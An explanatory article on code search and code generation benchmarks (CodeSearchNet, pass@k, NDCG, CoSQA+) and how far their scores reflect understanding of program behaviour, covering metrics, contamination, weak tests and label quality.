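# Benchmarks for code search and code generation, and how far they measure understanding of code

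## What code benchmarks measure and what understanding code could mean

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models learn from very large amounts of text, much of it computer code, to predict what comes next. Programming is now one of their main uses.

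Unlike an essay or a translation, code can be checked by running it on a computer. This makes scores easy to produce and compare. People may also take a high score to mean that a model understands code. How far the score supports that claim depends on the task, how the score is calculated, and what "understand" means.

### Three tasks

Code search ranks pieces of code by how well they answer a query in ordinary language. If a programmer types "read JSON data" (JSON is a common format for storing data as text), a good system ranks the function `deserialize_JSON_obj_from_stream` near the top. This example comes from *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a benchmark for finding functions from a description. Plain keyword search often fails here because the query and the function name share only the word "JSON". Many newer systems use an embedding model,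 which turns text or code into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training pushes the vectors of a function and its description close together, so the system can search by finding the code whose vector is nearest to the query's (Khalifa, 2019, *Semantic Source Code Search*).

In program writing, the model receives the first line of a function and its docstring, the programmer's description of the function, and has to write the rest. In one problem from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the docstring describes a function that returns a list with every element increased by 1, so `[1, 2, 3]` becomes `[2, 3, 4]`. The single line `return [i + 1 for i in l]` solves it. Graders run the function on inputs they know the correct outputs for. These checks are called hidden tests when the model does not see them.

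In a repair task, the model has to fix existing software. Suppose users of a calendar program complain that it loses every event on 29 February. The model is given the complaint and the whole repository, the folder containing the project's files. It has to find the faulty line, perhaps in a date-checking function not named in the complaint, and change it without breaking anything else. The model usually works as a coding agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. After the edit, a previously failing test that saves an event on 29 February should pass, and the tests that passed before should still pass. The developers' own fix, known as the gold patch, is the reference solution, but the model's edit need not resemble it.

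### Scoring a ranked list

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of one divided by the rank of the first right answer. If three queries have their first right answers at ranks 1, 4 and 10, the values are 1, 0.25 and 0.10, and the MRR is 1.35 / 3 = 0.45. Changes near the top of the ranking matter most. Moving the first right answer from first place to second lowers a query's value by 0.5, while moving it from tenth to eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01. Results below the first right answer don't affect the score, which is reasonable when each query has exactly one right function but discards useful information when several would help.

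Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, measures how well a system ranks results of differing quality. In *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) argued for measures of this kind because documents are not equally relevant to a user, and a system should get credit for ranking the best ones first. People grade each result. Husain and colleagues used a scale from 0 (totally irrelevant) to 3 (code that the annotator would copy with minor changes). The metric divides each grade by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the quotients, and divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order. The calculation for a list graded 3, 0, 2 is as follows.

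| Rank | Divisor, log₂(rank + 1) | Actual grade | Contribution | Grade in the best order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | 4.00 | | 4.26 |

The NDCG is 4.00 / 4.26, or about 0.94. Here the gain equals the grade. Another common version sets the gain to 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, and the same list then scores 0.96, so scores from different sources are comparable only if they use the same gain rule. Missing grades are a bigger problem, because nobody can grade millions of functions against every query, and a tool gets no credit for finding a good function that no one has graded. Husain and colleagues therefore computed NDCG twice, once over only the graded functions and once over the whole collection.

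Neither MRR nor NDCG involves running any code. The grades record a person's impression that a function fits the query, and under the annotation instructions in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, annotators did not need to be certain the code was correct.

### Scoring programs by running them

An obvious way to grade a written program would be to compare its text with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues rejected this because a large and varied set of programs does the same job as any given reference, and a text comparison marks most of them down. They ran the programs on tests instead and reported pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k programs sampled from a model passes all tests. For one problem, with n samples of which c are right, the formula is

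pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k that contain only wrong programs. With 20 samples of which 4 are right, pass@1 is 1 − 16/20 = 0.20. For pass@5 there are 15,504 ways to pick five programs from the twenty, and 4,368 of them contain no right one, so the score is 1 − 4,368/15,504, or about 0.72. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

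Two simpler methods have flaws. Sampling only five programs and checking whether any passes scores each problem as 0 or 1, so the result varies widely from run to run. Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵ gives 0.67, but this estimate is too low on average. The formula of Chen and colleagues averages over every possible group of five from the twenty independent samples, and it is unbiased because each group is itself a set of five independent samples.

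As Chen and colleagues point out, a pass@5 of 0.72 is the success rate of an oracle who already knows the tests and picks the best of five programs. In this example, a user who takes one program and has no tests has a 0.20 chance of getting a working one. Pass@k also requires the samples to be independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that use the number of test cases as n, which makes the result meaningless as a probability of success. An agent's attempts are not independent if it reads the error from the first before making the second.

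### What a program does and how it looks

Program semantics is what a program does when it runs, as opposed to how its text looks. The two can come apart in either direction. These Python functions look different:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(n + 1):
        s += i
    return s

def f(k):
    return k * (k + 1) // 2
```

Both add up the whole numbers from 0 to the given number, so both turn 4 into 10. The next two look almost identical:

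```python
def passed(score):
    return score > 50

def passed(score):
    return score >= 50
```

They differ by one character, and they disagree about a score of exactly 50.

Researchers define "behaving alike" in several ways. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) use the word functionality only for the mapping from inputs to outputs, including relevant effects outside the program. By that standard, `total` and `f` are the same for any n of zero or more. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, use a finer definition based on traces. A trace is the sequence of states a program passes through on a given input, and the program's meaning is the collection of all its traces. On the input 4, the loop in `total` passes through the partial sums 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, and `f` does not, so their traces differ. Li, Wei and colleagues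 (2025), in *EquiBench*, a benchmark of program pairs that may or may not be equivalent, vary the definition with the kind of code. They require matching states at corresponding points for one set of C programs, but only the same mathematical result, rounding errors aside, for programs that run on graphics processors.

A semantics-preserving change alters a program's text but not its behavior. The standard example is consistently renaming an identifier, which is a name the programmer chose for a function, variable or type. Replacing `s` with `var0` everywhere in `total` does not change what the function does. Renaming can break programs that look up a function by its name while running or exchange names with outside software, and Shen and colleagues leave such cases out of their experiments.

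### Why tests cannot settle the matter

Suppose a grader tests whether `total` and `f` agree on 0, 1, 10 and 1,000. They agree on all four, and also on −1, where both return 0. On −2, `total` returns 0 because the loop never starts, while `f` returns 1. The five matching results don't reveal this difference, and whether it counts as an error depends on whether the task description allows negative numbers.

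Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, illustrated the general problem with a hardware circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats the circuit as a closed box can therefore test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

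The rule has exceptions. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, 101 runs can check `passed` on every possible input. A person can also reason from the code itself, using a short proof by induction to show that `total` and `f` agree for every n from zero up. But as Li and colleagues note, no algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs and always finish. For any program P, we can build a new one that first runs P and then returns 0. If and only if P eventually stops, the new program is equivalent to one that just returns 0. An algorithm for equivalence would therefore also decide whether any given program stops, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

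### Three things "understanding" may mean

In the most practical sense, a model understands code if it writes programs that work on cases not shown in the examples, or correctly predicts what an existing program will do with an input the model has not seen. Testing this requires questions that a model cannot answer from style or memory. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes one way to build them, which is to give the model a program, an input and an output, and ask whether the program produces that output from that input. The wrong outputs come from running the same program on a different input, so they look as natural as the right ones. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) goes further and also supplies the formal rules of the programming language, in some cases altered. The model must determine whether the program runs or which rule it breaks,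 and patterns learned from ordinary code then do not help, or even hinder it. Determining whether two programs are equivalent is harder still in principle, because it depends on their behavior on all inputs.

Understanding may also mean giving stable answers when an edit changes a program's text but not its behavior, as a model should if its answers depend on what the program does. Testing this requires comparing the same model on the same programs before and after the edit. *When Names Disappear* (2025) removes names and comments step by step. Shen and colleagues replace names with similar ones, then with blank placeholders, and then with misleading names borrowed from an unrelated program. The misleading names are more informative because a wrong answer that matches them can be traced to them.

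A drop in the score after renaming is hard to interpret, though. A function that multiplies a number by 0.2 may compute a tax or a tip, and its behavior is the same either way. *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context* (2025) describes program comprehension in people as the process by which developers understand a program's function, structure and behavior, and people use names for this too. A model that does worse without names may therefore have lost information it needed if the question concerns the function's purpose, but names that do not affect execution should not matter if the question is what the function returns for the input 7. Stable answers are also weak evidence of understanding on their own, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

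In the remaining sense, a model understands code if its internal states track the states of the program. Jin and Rinard tested this directly by training a small model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. They showed it the grid before and after each program, but never the steps between. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle lay ahead from the model's internal states as it wrote each command. The experiment tests the hypothesis that a model trained only on text learns surface patterns and no meaning.

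However, a probe could succeed even if the model stored only a record of the commands, because the probe itself might have learned to work out the robot's position from that record. Jin and Rinard control for this by training new probes on altered meanings, where, for example, the command to turn right turns the robot left. If the model stored only the text, the new probes should do about as well as the old ones. If they do worse, the model's states fit the true meanings better than the invented ones. Even then, the probe shows only that the information is present, and testing whether the model uses it requires another experiment that changes the internal state and observes the output.

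A model that understands code in one sense may not understand it in another. It may predict outputs well for familiar kinds of program but make mistakes when someone renames the variables. It may also have accurate internal states for a toy language and still write faulty code in a real one.

### How a score can mislead

Word matching is the most obvious problem in code search. The query "convert feet to metres" contains the same words as "convert metres to feet", so a system that counts shared words will highly rank a function with that description, even though it does the opposite conversion. If the descriptions and names in a benchmark usually share words with the right code, such a system can score well without understanding what the code does.

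Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data, which can let the model reproduce an answer it has seen. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand to avoid this. Their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, where more than ten repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns that memory of partial answers or closely related material can also undermine a result, and that years of tuning methods to one popular benchmark have a similar effect.

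Tests can produce false positives, where they accept a wrong program, and false negatives, where they reject a correct one. If the tests try `passed` only on 30 and 80, both versions pass, whatever result the task description requires for 50. A correct program may fail because the tests require the exact wording of an error message that the task never specified. False positives raise a benchmark score and false negatives lower it, and a benchmark can have both at once.

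Tasks may also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Results on it would not predict performance on larger numbers. Similarly, a collection of ten-line functions is a poor sample of work on a large repository, even if its tests are perfect.

All of these raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is named for. The term comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that the question arises whenever no single outcome or agreed pool of tasks fully defines the quality being measured. Understanding of code is one such quality. Reporting that a model solved 80% of a set of problems requires no theory, but concluding that it understands programs does, because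 the same score could have other explanations.

In their imaginary example, scores on a questionnaire correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Researchers can find out which by looking for situations where the two explanations predict different results, such as a threat to the students' money instead of their grades. Researchers also compare tests with one another. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

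The same method applies to code. If word matching produced a high score, the score should drop when the names in the code change. If memorization produced it, the score should drop on problems published after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If weak tests produced it, the score should drop when graders add more tests to the same problems. A model that worked from what the programs do should show little drop in any of these cases, except where the task required information in the names.

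## CodeSearchNet: finding functions from a description

GitHub and Microsoft Research released CodeSearchNet in September 2019 to try to provide a standard dataset for code search. According to GitHub's *Introducing the CodeSearchNet challenge* (2019), GitHub had begun to use machine learning in its own code search but could not measure its progress because no such dataset existed.

CodeSearchNet includes two tests. In the Corpus test, the query is a function's own docstring, and the system must find that function among 999 others (distractors). In the Challenge, the query is a phrase like those people type into a search engine, and the system searches the whole collection for functions that programmers have graded as useful.

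| | Corpus test | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The target function's docstring | One of 99 search phrases |
| Candidates | The target and 999 distractors | The whole collection |
| Right answers | Exactly one | Any number, graded 0 to 3 |
| Basis for the answer | Docstring and function stood together in a repository | 4,026 grades from volunteers |
| Score | MRR | NDCG |

The 2019 model that scored highest on the Corpus test scored lower than a much simpler model on the Challenge. Even so, most later work reported results on the Corpus test.

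### Building the Corpus

Husain and colleagues collected code from public GitHub repositories, excluding forks. They kept only projects that at least one other project used and whose license explicitly allowed redistribution. A parser split the code into functions, and a pattern-matching rule extracted the documentation. This produced about 6.5 million functions in six languages, 2.3 million of them with documentation.

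| Language | Functions | With documentation | Grades in the Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 726,768 | 347,789 | 166 |
| Java | 1,569,889 | 542,991 | 823 |
| JavaScript | 1,857,835 | 157,988 | 319 |
| PHP | 977,821 | 717,313 | 314 |
| Python | 1,156,085 | 503,502 | 2,089 |
| Ruby | 164,048 | 57,393 | 315 |

Docstrings differ from search queries, and Husain and colleagues designed several of their filters to make the two more similar. They kept only the first paragraph of each docstring, because queries are short and later paragraphs tend to discuss arguments and return values. They removed pairs whose description had fewer than three tokens (words or symbols), which they did not expect to be informative. They also removed functions of fewer than three lines, many of which are unfinished or only read or set a value. They excluded any function with "test" in its name, which also rules out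 names like `get_latest_version`. They also excluded constructors, which create new objects, and standard methods such as Python's `__str__`. Finally, they kept only one function from each group of near-identical ones, to remove auto-generated and copied code.

The recommended split for CodeSearchNet is 80% of the pairs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The Python data that researchers use is split closer to 90, 5 and 5. *Approaching Code Search for Python as a Translation Retrieval Problem* (2024) reports 412,178 training pairs, 23,107 validation pairs and 22,176 test pairs. According to *CodeSearchNet by GitHub*, a page by Weights & Biases, which hosted the leaderboard, all code from one repository is in the same part, so a model is not tested on code from a repository it trained on.

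### Ninety-nine queries and 4,026 grades

For the Challenge, Husain and colleagues collected common Bing searches that often led people to click on code, and added rewritten questions from StaQC, a dataset drawn from the programming site Stack Overflow. They then deleted queries that were plainly technical keywords, such as the exact function name `tf.gather_nd`. These would have been the easiest to answer with a keyword search.

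Husain and colleagues could not have every function graded for every query, so they used pooling: they ran their own baseline systems, merged the results, and took the top ten functions per query and language as candidates. Volunteers with experience in the language then saw one query and one function at a time, in random order, with a link to the original file. They gave a 2 if the function did more or less what they wanted and could serve as a basis for their own code, and a 1 if it was not what they were looking for but contained useful hints.

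More than half of the grades were for Python functions, and these were spread almost evenly across the four levels. Go functions received 166 grades, fewer than two per query, and only 11 of them were a 3. The Python results therefore rest on far more evidence than those for the other languages.

More than one person graded 891 of the query-function pairs. Their agreement was 0.47 on a form of Cohen's kappa, which Husain and colleagues call moderate. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The volunteers' notes explain some of the disagreement. Some gave lower grades to code that worked but was slow, insecure or hard to read. Others were unsure how to grade a function that relied on helper functions elsewhere in its project. The query "how to determine if a string is a valid word" can be read in several ways, depending on what counts as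 valid. The grades therefore reflect a function's quality and how easily someone could reuse it, as well as what it does, so a system that identified exactly what every function does would still fall short of a perfect score.

### The baseline models

The baselines are embedding models with two encoders, one for descriptions and one for functions, and each produces a vector of 128 numbers. The models split names in the code into their parts, so `camelCase` becomes "camel" and "case".

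Husain and colleagues tried four kinds of encoder. The neural bag of words learns a vector for each word and combines these vectors without regard to word order. A convolutional network processes short runs of neighboring tokens, and a recurrent network processes the sequence token by token in both directions. Self-attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, adjusts each token's vector based on all the others.

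Training minimizes this loss over N pairs of function and description:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cᵢ · dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ · dᵢ) ]

Here cᵢ is the vector of function i, dᵢ is the vector of its description, and the dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The fraction is the right function's share of the total. Suppose a description's inner product is 2 with its own function and 1 and 0 with two others. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the right function's share is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the first inner product to 4, the share rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07.

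The loss rewards a model for distinguishing a function from the others in the comparison. If the others deal with unrelated topics, one distinctive shared word may be enough to identify the right one. The Corpus test has the same weakness because its design doesn't ensure that the 999 distractors include functions similar to the correct one.

For a comparison without neural networks, Husain and colleagues ran ElasticSearch, a widely used keyword search engine, with its default settings on the names and text of functions.

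### The reversal

These are the 2019 results for Python. "Graded only" is NDCG over the functions that people graded, and "whole collection" is NDCG over everything.

| System | Corpus test, MRR | Challenge, graded only | Challenge, whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 0.692 | 0.560 | 0.367 |
| Self-attention for text, bag of words for code | 0.611 | 0.583 | 0.422 |
| Bag of words | 0.581 | 0.582 | 0.448 |
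| Convolutional network | 0.571 | 0.473 | 0.242 |
| Recurrent network | 0.321 | 0.193 | 0.070 |
| ElasticSearch | not run | 0.406 | 0.256 |

When the query was a docstring, self-attention beat the bag of words in Python, Go, Java and PHP, by a wide margin in Python. The bag of words won in JavaScript and Ruby, which have the fewest documented functions to train on. On the Challenge, where the queries are things a person might type, the bag of words won in all six languages.

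Husain and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that documentation is a poor match for search queries as training data, so a model with more capacity may get better at a task that is not search. The second is that the bag of words is particularly good at matching keywords, and they cite the competitive scores of the keyword engine, ElasticSearch, as evidence. The Python results support this only weakly. Over the whole collection, ElasticSearch narrowly beat the convolutional network and easily beat the recurrent one, but it was far behind the bag of words, which, unlike a keyword engine, can learn that "load" and "read" often go together. The figures are stronger evidence that word order and context, which self-attention can use and the bag of words cannot, did not help on these queries.

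For the Corpus test, the paper's "Avg" column gives the bag of words 0.617, but the mean of its six language scores is 0.518. *CodeBERT* (2020), which introduced a model discussed below, explains that for the "Avg" column the system had to find the answer among candidates in all six languages. This probably makes the task easier, since a function in the wrong language is easy to rule out. The scores for single languages are not affected.

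### Shared words and inverse functions

Husain and colleagues acknowledged that programmers often write a function and its docstring at the same time, using the same words for both. A programmer who calls a function `parse_config_file` is likely to describe it as "Parse the config file", but someone searching for it who has not seen that name may ask how to load settings. They also noted that some docstrings are out of date and some are in languages other than English.

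The CodeSearchNet paper also reports that existing search methods seemed to work mainly on identifiers, and made no explicit use of control flow (the order in which a program's steps run) or data flow (where each value comes from). The clearest sign was that the systems repeatedly returned functions that do the reverse of what the query describes, such as `stringToInt` for "convert int to string".

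The bag-of-words model cannot avoid this error because it ignores word order. It gives "convert int to string" and "convert string to int" the same vector, so it must return the same list for both. It was still the best baseline on the Challenge, which shows that a system can lead the ranking without being able to distinguish a request from its opposite. Evidently, either too few queries depended on direction to change the ranking, or the other models handled those queries badly too.

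### How pooling penalizes new systems

The graded functions came from the baselines' own top results, so missing grades hurt later systems most.

Suppose volunteers have graded two functions for a query, one with a 3 and one with a 2. A new system puts three excellent but ungraded functions first and these two in fourth and fifth place. The ungraded functions add nothing to its gain, which is 3/log₂5 + 2/log₂6, or 2.07, against 4.26 for the best possible order. Its NDCG over the whole collection is therefore only 0.48, even though a user would be very happy with the results. If the score counts only graded functions, the same list gets a perfect 1.00, but it would also get 1.00 if the top three functions were useless. The score a new system deserves lies somewhere between the two.

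Pooling may also have affected how the baselines ranked against each other. In Python, the bag-of-words baseline led the self-attention baseline by 0.081 over the whole collection but by only 0.022 among graded functions. If the merged candidate lists happened to resemble the bag-of-words results more closely, part of the larger gap would be an artifact of pooling. The smaller gap could be noise, since it is based on 99 queries and the published tables give no margins of error. In Ruby, JavaScript and Go, the bag-of-words baseline led by more than 0.10 even among graded functions, though these languages had far fewer grades.

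The search index is another source of error. The baselines used Annoy, a tool that finds approximate nearest neighbors, to search millions of vectors quickly, and they did worse when the index was too coarse. An outside participant, Rok Novosel, also found an indexing bug that had significantly distorted the results. A Challenge score therefore depends partly on engineering unrelated to how well a model represents code.

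### How the easier test became the standard

When GitHub launched CodeSearchNet, it planned to add queries, languages and grades "over the next few months", but the Weights & Biases leaderboard page still describes 99 queries and six languages. GitHub has archived the project's repository, which last changed on 31 January 2022 according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source projects.

Researchers moved to the Corpus test instead, which is attractive because it needs no human grading and has more than 22,000 test queries in Python alone. *CodeBERT* reported MRR with 999 distractors for each query and described it as the official metric, although the leaderboard used NDCG.

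CodeBERT, a language model trained on code and its documentation together, reached an MRR of 0.869 in Python in 2020, compared with 0.692 for the 2019 self-attention model. In the same paper, RoBERTa, whose initial training used ordinary text rather than a code collection, scored 0.809 after further training on the docstring pairs. Most of the improvement over 2019 thus came from a better model of language, which fits the view that the test is largely about words.

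*GraphCodeBERT* (2020) filtered out low-quality queries with handwritten rules and made the test harder by ranking each function against the whole code corpus instead of 999 distractors. In Python, the MRR of the bag-of-words baseline fell from 0.581 to 0.161, and that of the self-attention baseline fell from 0.692 to 0.398. The filtering should, if anything, have raised the scores, so the larger set of candidates probably caused the drop. GraphCodeBERT scored 0.692 in this setting, the same as the self-attention baseline had scored with 1,000 candidates. An MRR on CodeSearchNet is therefore hard to interpret without the number of candidates.

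GraphCodeBERT also addressed the open problem of data flow by training the model with a graph that links each variable to the places its value comes from. In one demonstration, a function computes both the sum and the mean of an array, and its comment correctly says that it returns the sum. When the researchers changed the code to return the mean, the version without data flow still gave the comment an 86% chance of being right. The full version gave it 46%, just low enough to reject it.

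This is one chosen example, but it shows the kind of distinction a model must draw to follow what a program does. On the benchmark, removing data flow lowered the average MRR over the six languages only from 0.713 to 0.693. Either the model draws such distinctions less often than the example suggests, or the Corpus test seldom requires them.

By 2022, the best Python score on the version with 1,000 candidates was close to the maximum. HyperAI's *Code Search On Codesearchnet*, a public table of results, lists cpt-code S, an embedding model from that year, at 99.8 out of 100. The table is only a rough guide, because it mixes test settings and prints CodeBERT's Go score in the Python column and its Python score in the Java column.

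### Noise in the queries

Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Building High-quality Training Datasets for Neural Code Search*, examined how closely the docstrings resemble real queries. They read 3,949 of the Java comments, about 1%, and listed features that people rarely type into a search box. These included web addresses, HTML tags, questions to colleagues ("Is this a name declaration?"), rows of equals signs, and the single word "DEPRECATED". Over a third of all 394,471 Java comments had at least one such feature.

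Some of the queries in that third are usable after cleaning. Sun and colleagues kept comments that merely contained HTML tags or parentheses, and deleted only the tags or the bracketed text. But their list misses comments that look normal and don't describe a function to search for, such as "Use of this property requires Java 6".

Sun and colleagues built a second filter to catch comments of that kind. They trained a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses a text and then tries to reconstruct it, on the titles of Stack Overflow questions. The model reconstructs comments more accurately when they resemble those titles, so they sorted the comments into two groups by reconstruction error and discarded the group with the higher error.

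They then trained search models on the data before and after cleaning, and tested them on three sets of queries whose answers people had checked. The MRR of DeepCS, a well-known code search model, rose by an average of 19.2% relative to its earlier value, and the share of queries with a right answer in first place rose by 21.3%, even though the model had less training data. This supports what Husain and colleagues had suspected about the mismatch between documentation and queries. It also casts doubt on the Corpus test, because that test's queries come from the same source as the noisy training data.

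### Near-duplicates and training overlap

Contamination is a further concern, and one form of it is near-copies of test functions in the training data. Husain and colleagues addressed these with a method that comes partly from *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018) by Miltiadis Allamanis, who also helped create CodeSearchNet. The method compares the names and literal values in two pieces of code and treats the pieces as duplicates if they overlap enough. Allamanis had found substantial duplication in many earlier datasets.

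The amount of duplication left in CodeSearchNet is less clear than recent papers suggest. Karaman and Akarsu (2025), in *Code2Doc*, state that 15–25% of its test samples are near-duplicates of training data. They did not measure this, and the only source they cite is the paper by Allamanis, which appeared nine months before CodeSearchNet. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeat the figure in *Beyond Retrieval*, which introduced the newer benchmark CoREB. Karaman and Akarsu also found that only 25.6% of the functions they had collected themselves survived strict quality filtering, and *Beyond Retrieval* applies this finding to CodeSearchNet-style data. It also credits Husain and colleagues with calling the docstring task "overly simplistic", but their 2019 paper does not contain that phrase.

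*Automatic Semantic Augmentation of Language Model Prompts (for Code Summarization)* (2023), by contrast, praises CodeSearchNet as carefully de-duplicated. None of these papers gives a count of the duplicates that remain. Since the creators removed near-copies and kept each repository in one part, the 15–25% figure deserves no weight until someone measures it.

Overlap between CodeSearchNet and other datasets is better documented. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared it with five datasets used to adapt and test code models. In three of them, between 13% and 23% of the samples had a near-copy in CodeSearchNet, and in the other two, fewer than 5% did. A model first trained on CodeSearchNet may therefore be tested on code similar to its training data, even when the test comes from another dataset.

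To measure the effect, Hernández López and colleagues trained two models from scratch on about 129,000 functions each. One training set included the 29,000 functions that overlapped with the other datasets, and the other replaced them with different functions. They then trained both models further on a code search task and tested them only on the overlapping functions. The model that had seen these functions in its initial training scored an MRR of 79.04 out of 100, and the other scored 78.31, a statistically significant but very small difference. The difference grew to about 1.2 points with lighter methods of further training, which change less of what a model has already learned.

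CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and a similar model, UniXcoder, also showed signs of such exposure. When Hernández López and colleagues froze more of each model's layers during further training, the gap between its scores on familiar and unfamiliar functions widened. The same had happened with their own exposed model but not with the clean one. This indicates that the models retained something from the overlapping functions, but it does not measure how many points they gained.

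The Corpus test itself is exposed more directly, because its functions have been on GitHub, with their docstrings, since before 2019. A model trained on public code may well have seen the queries next to their answers. It is not quite clear whether even CodeBERT avoided this. *CodeBERT* states in a footnote that the model used only the training part, but the paper's table of training data lists 6,452,446 functions, the size of the entire Corpus. The table may simply repeat the dataset's totals. Outsiders usually cannot check whether newer models have seen the test, because their training data is larger and often secret.

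### What the dataset is still good for

CodeSearchNet remains useful for training. Xue and colleagues reject it as a test of search, but they used it to train their own system for reordering search results. It is also a convenient source of real functions for other experiments, including AdvTest, a Python version with altered names in the test functions.

An experiment in *CodeBERT* hid a `max` or `min` in a function and had the model choose between the two, given the docstring. CodeBERT was right 86% of the time when it was also given the rest of the function, but only 59% of the time when it was given just the code before the gap. Guessing would give 50%. The docstring alone was evidently not enough, and the code after the gap helped a lot.

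The CodeSearchNet Corpus can still show whether changing one part of a model helps it match descriptions with functions, as long as the data and candidates stay fixed. The comparison of GraphCodeBERT with and without data flow is one example. A model's absolute score is a poor guide to how well it would help someone searching for code.

The Challenge's human grades have remained more useful, because they record programmers' judgments of particular results. In *Generating Clarifying Questions for Query Refinement in Source Code Search*, Eberhart and McMillan (2022) used them to test a system that responds to a vague query with a question. The query "convert a float", for example, could mean turning a float (a number with a decimal point) into a whole number or text, or turning something else into a float. The system extracts phrases such as "convert float to string" from the names and comments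 of the functions it finds, asks which one the user means, and reorders the list. The grades let Eberhart and McMillan check that relevant functions moved up after each answer. They then gave search tasks to 12 programmers, who finished sooner with the questions than with a tool that suggested keywords.

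## CoSQA, CoIR and CoREB: code search with real queries and checked labels

The CodeSearchNet Challenge used real search phrases, but its 99 queries were too few to train a model on. Microsoft researchers built larger sets from Bing search logs. WebQueryTest, part of the CodeXGLUE collection of code benchmarks, has 1,046 Bing queries, each paired with one Python function. The model decides whether the function answers the query, so the test doesn't involve searching a collection. CoSQA, released in 2021, has 20,604 queries and can be used for either this yes-or-no task or search.

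### How CoSQA chose its pairs

To build *CoSQA*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) took Bing queries containing the word "python" and used a list of more than 100 keywords to remove those that a function could not answer. For example, a query with "versus" or "benefit" usually asks for a comparison, and one with "exception" usually comes from someone debugging. The keyword rules matched programmers' hand sorting on 82.4% of 250 queries.

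The functions came from CodeSearchNet. For each query, Huang and colleagues used a version of CodeBERT to find the function with the most similar vector, and discarded the pair if the similarity was below 0.5. More than 100 people with programming knowledge then judged the pairs, with at least three people judging each pair. A function that did more than the query required still counted as correct, so `is_listish`, which accepts lists, tuples and sets, is a correct match for "python check if argument is list". A function that only reads a file is not a correct match for "read write in the same file python", because it meets no more than half of the request.

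After Huang and colleagues removed the pairs that annotators disagreed on most, average agreement was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The larger weakness is that annotators saw only CodeBERT's top match for each query. They could reject it but not supply a better function, and nobody checked whether any of the other 6,266 functions in CoSQA also answered the query.

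### Checking labels by running code

In *CoSQA+*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2024) kept CoSQA's queries and looked for several correct functions for each. For each query, three embedding models scored the Python functions in CodeSearchNet that take an input and return a value, and the 20 with the highest average similarity became candidates. This gave 412,080 query-function pairs, too many for people to check. Gong and colleagues estimate that an expert who writes tests would need 34 minutes per pair, or about 234,000 hours in total.

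DeepSeek-V3, a language model, judges whether each query matches the code it is paired with, at a cost of about $257. It first sorts the pairs into clear matches, clear mismatches and unclear cases. The clear pairs, about two thirds of the total, are labeled without running any code. For each unclear pair, the model writes a test program with the outputs it expects, and the system runs the program in an isolated environment, installing any missing software packages. The model then reads the query, the code and the test results and makes the final decision.

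To measure the accuracy of these labels, three experts wrote and ran their own tests for 1,000 pairs. The automatic labels matched the experts' verdict 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.1% for people who only read the code and 88.3% for DeepSeek-V3 without tests. Without the step that repairs missing packages, tests often failed to run and accuracy fell to 85.4%, lower than DeepSeek-V3 achieved without tests.

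A function can pass its tests without answering the query. For "python get timestamp seconds since epoch", one candidate function converts a user-supplied date into seconds. DeepSeek-V3 wrote tests for that conversion, and the function passed them all. In the final step, the model correctly rejected the function because the query is for the current time. Other queries are ambiguous. "Slice every 5 items python" may mean taking the first five items, taking every fifth item, or cutting a list into groups of five.

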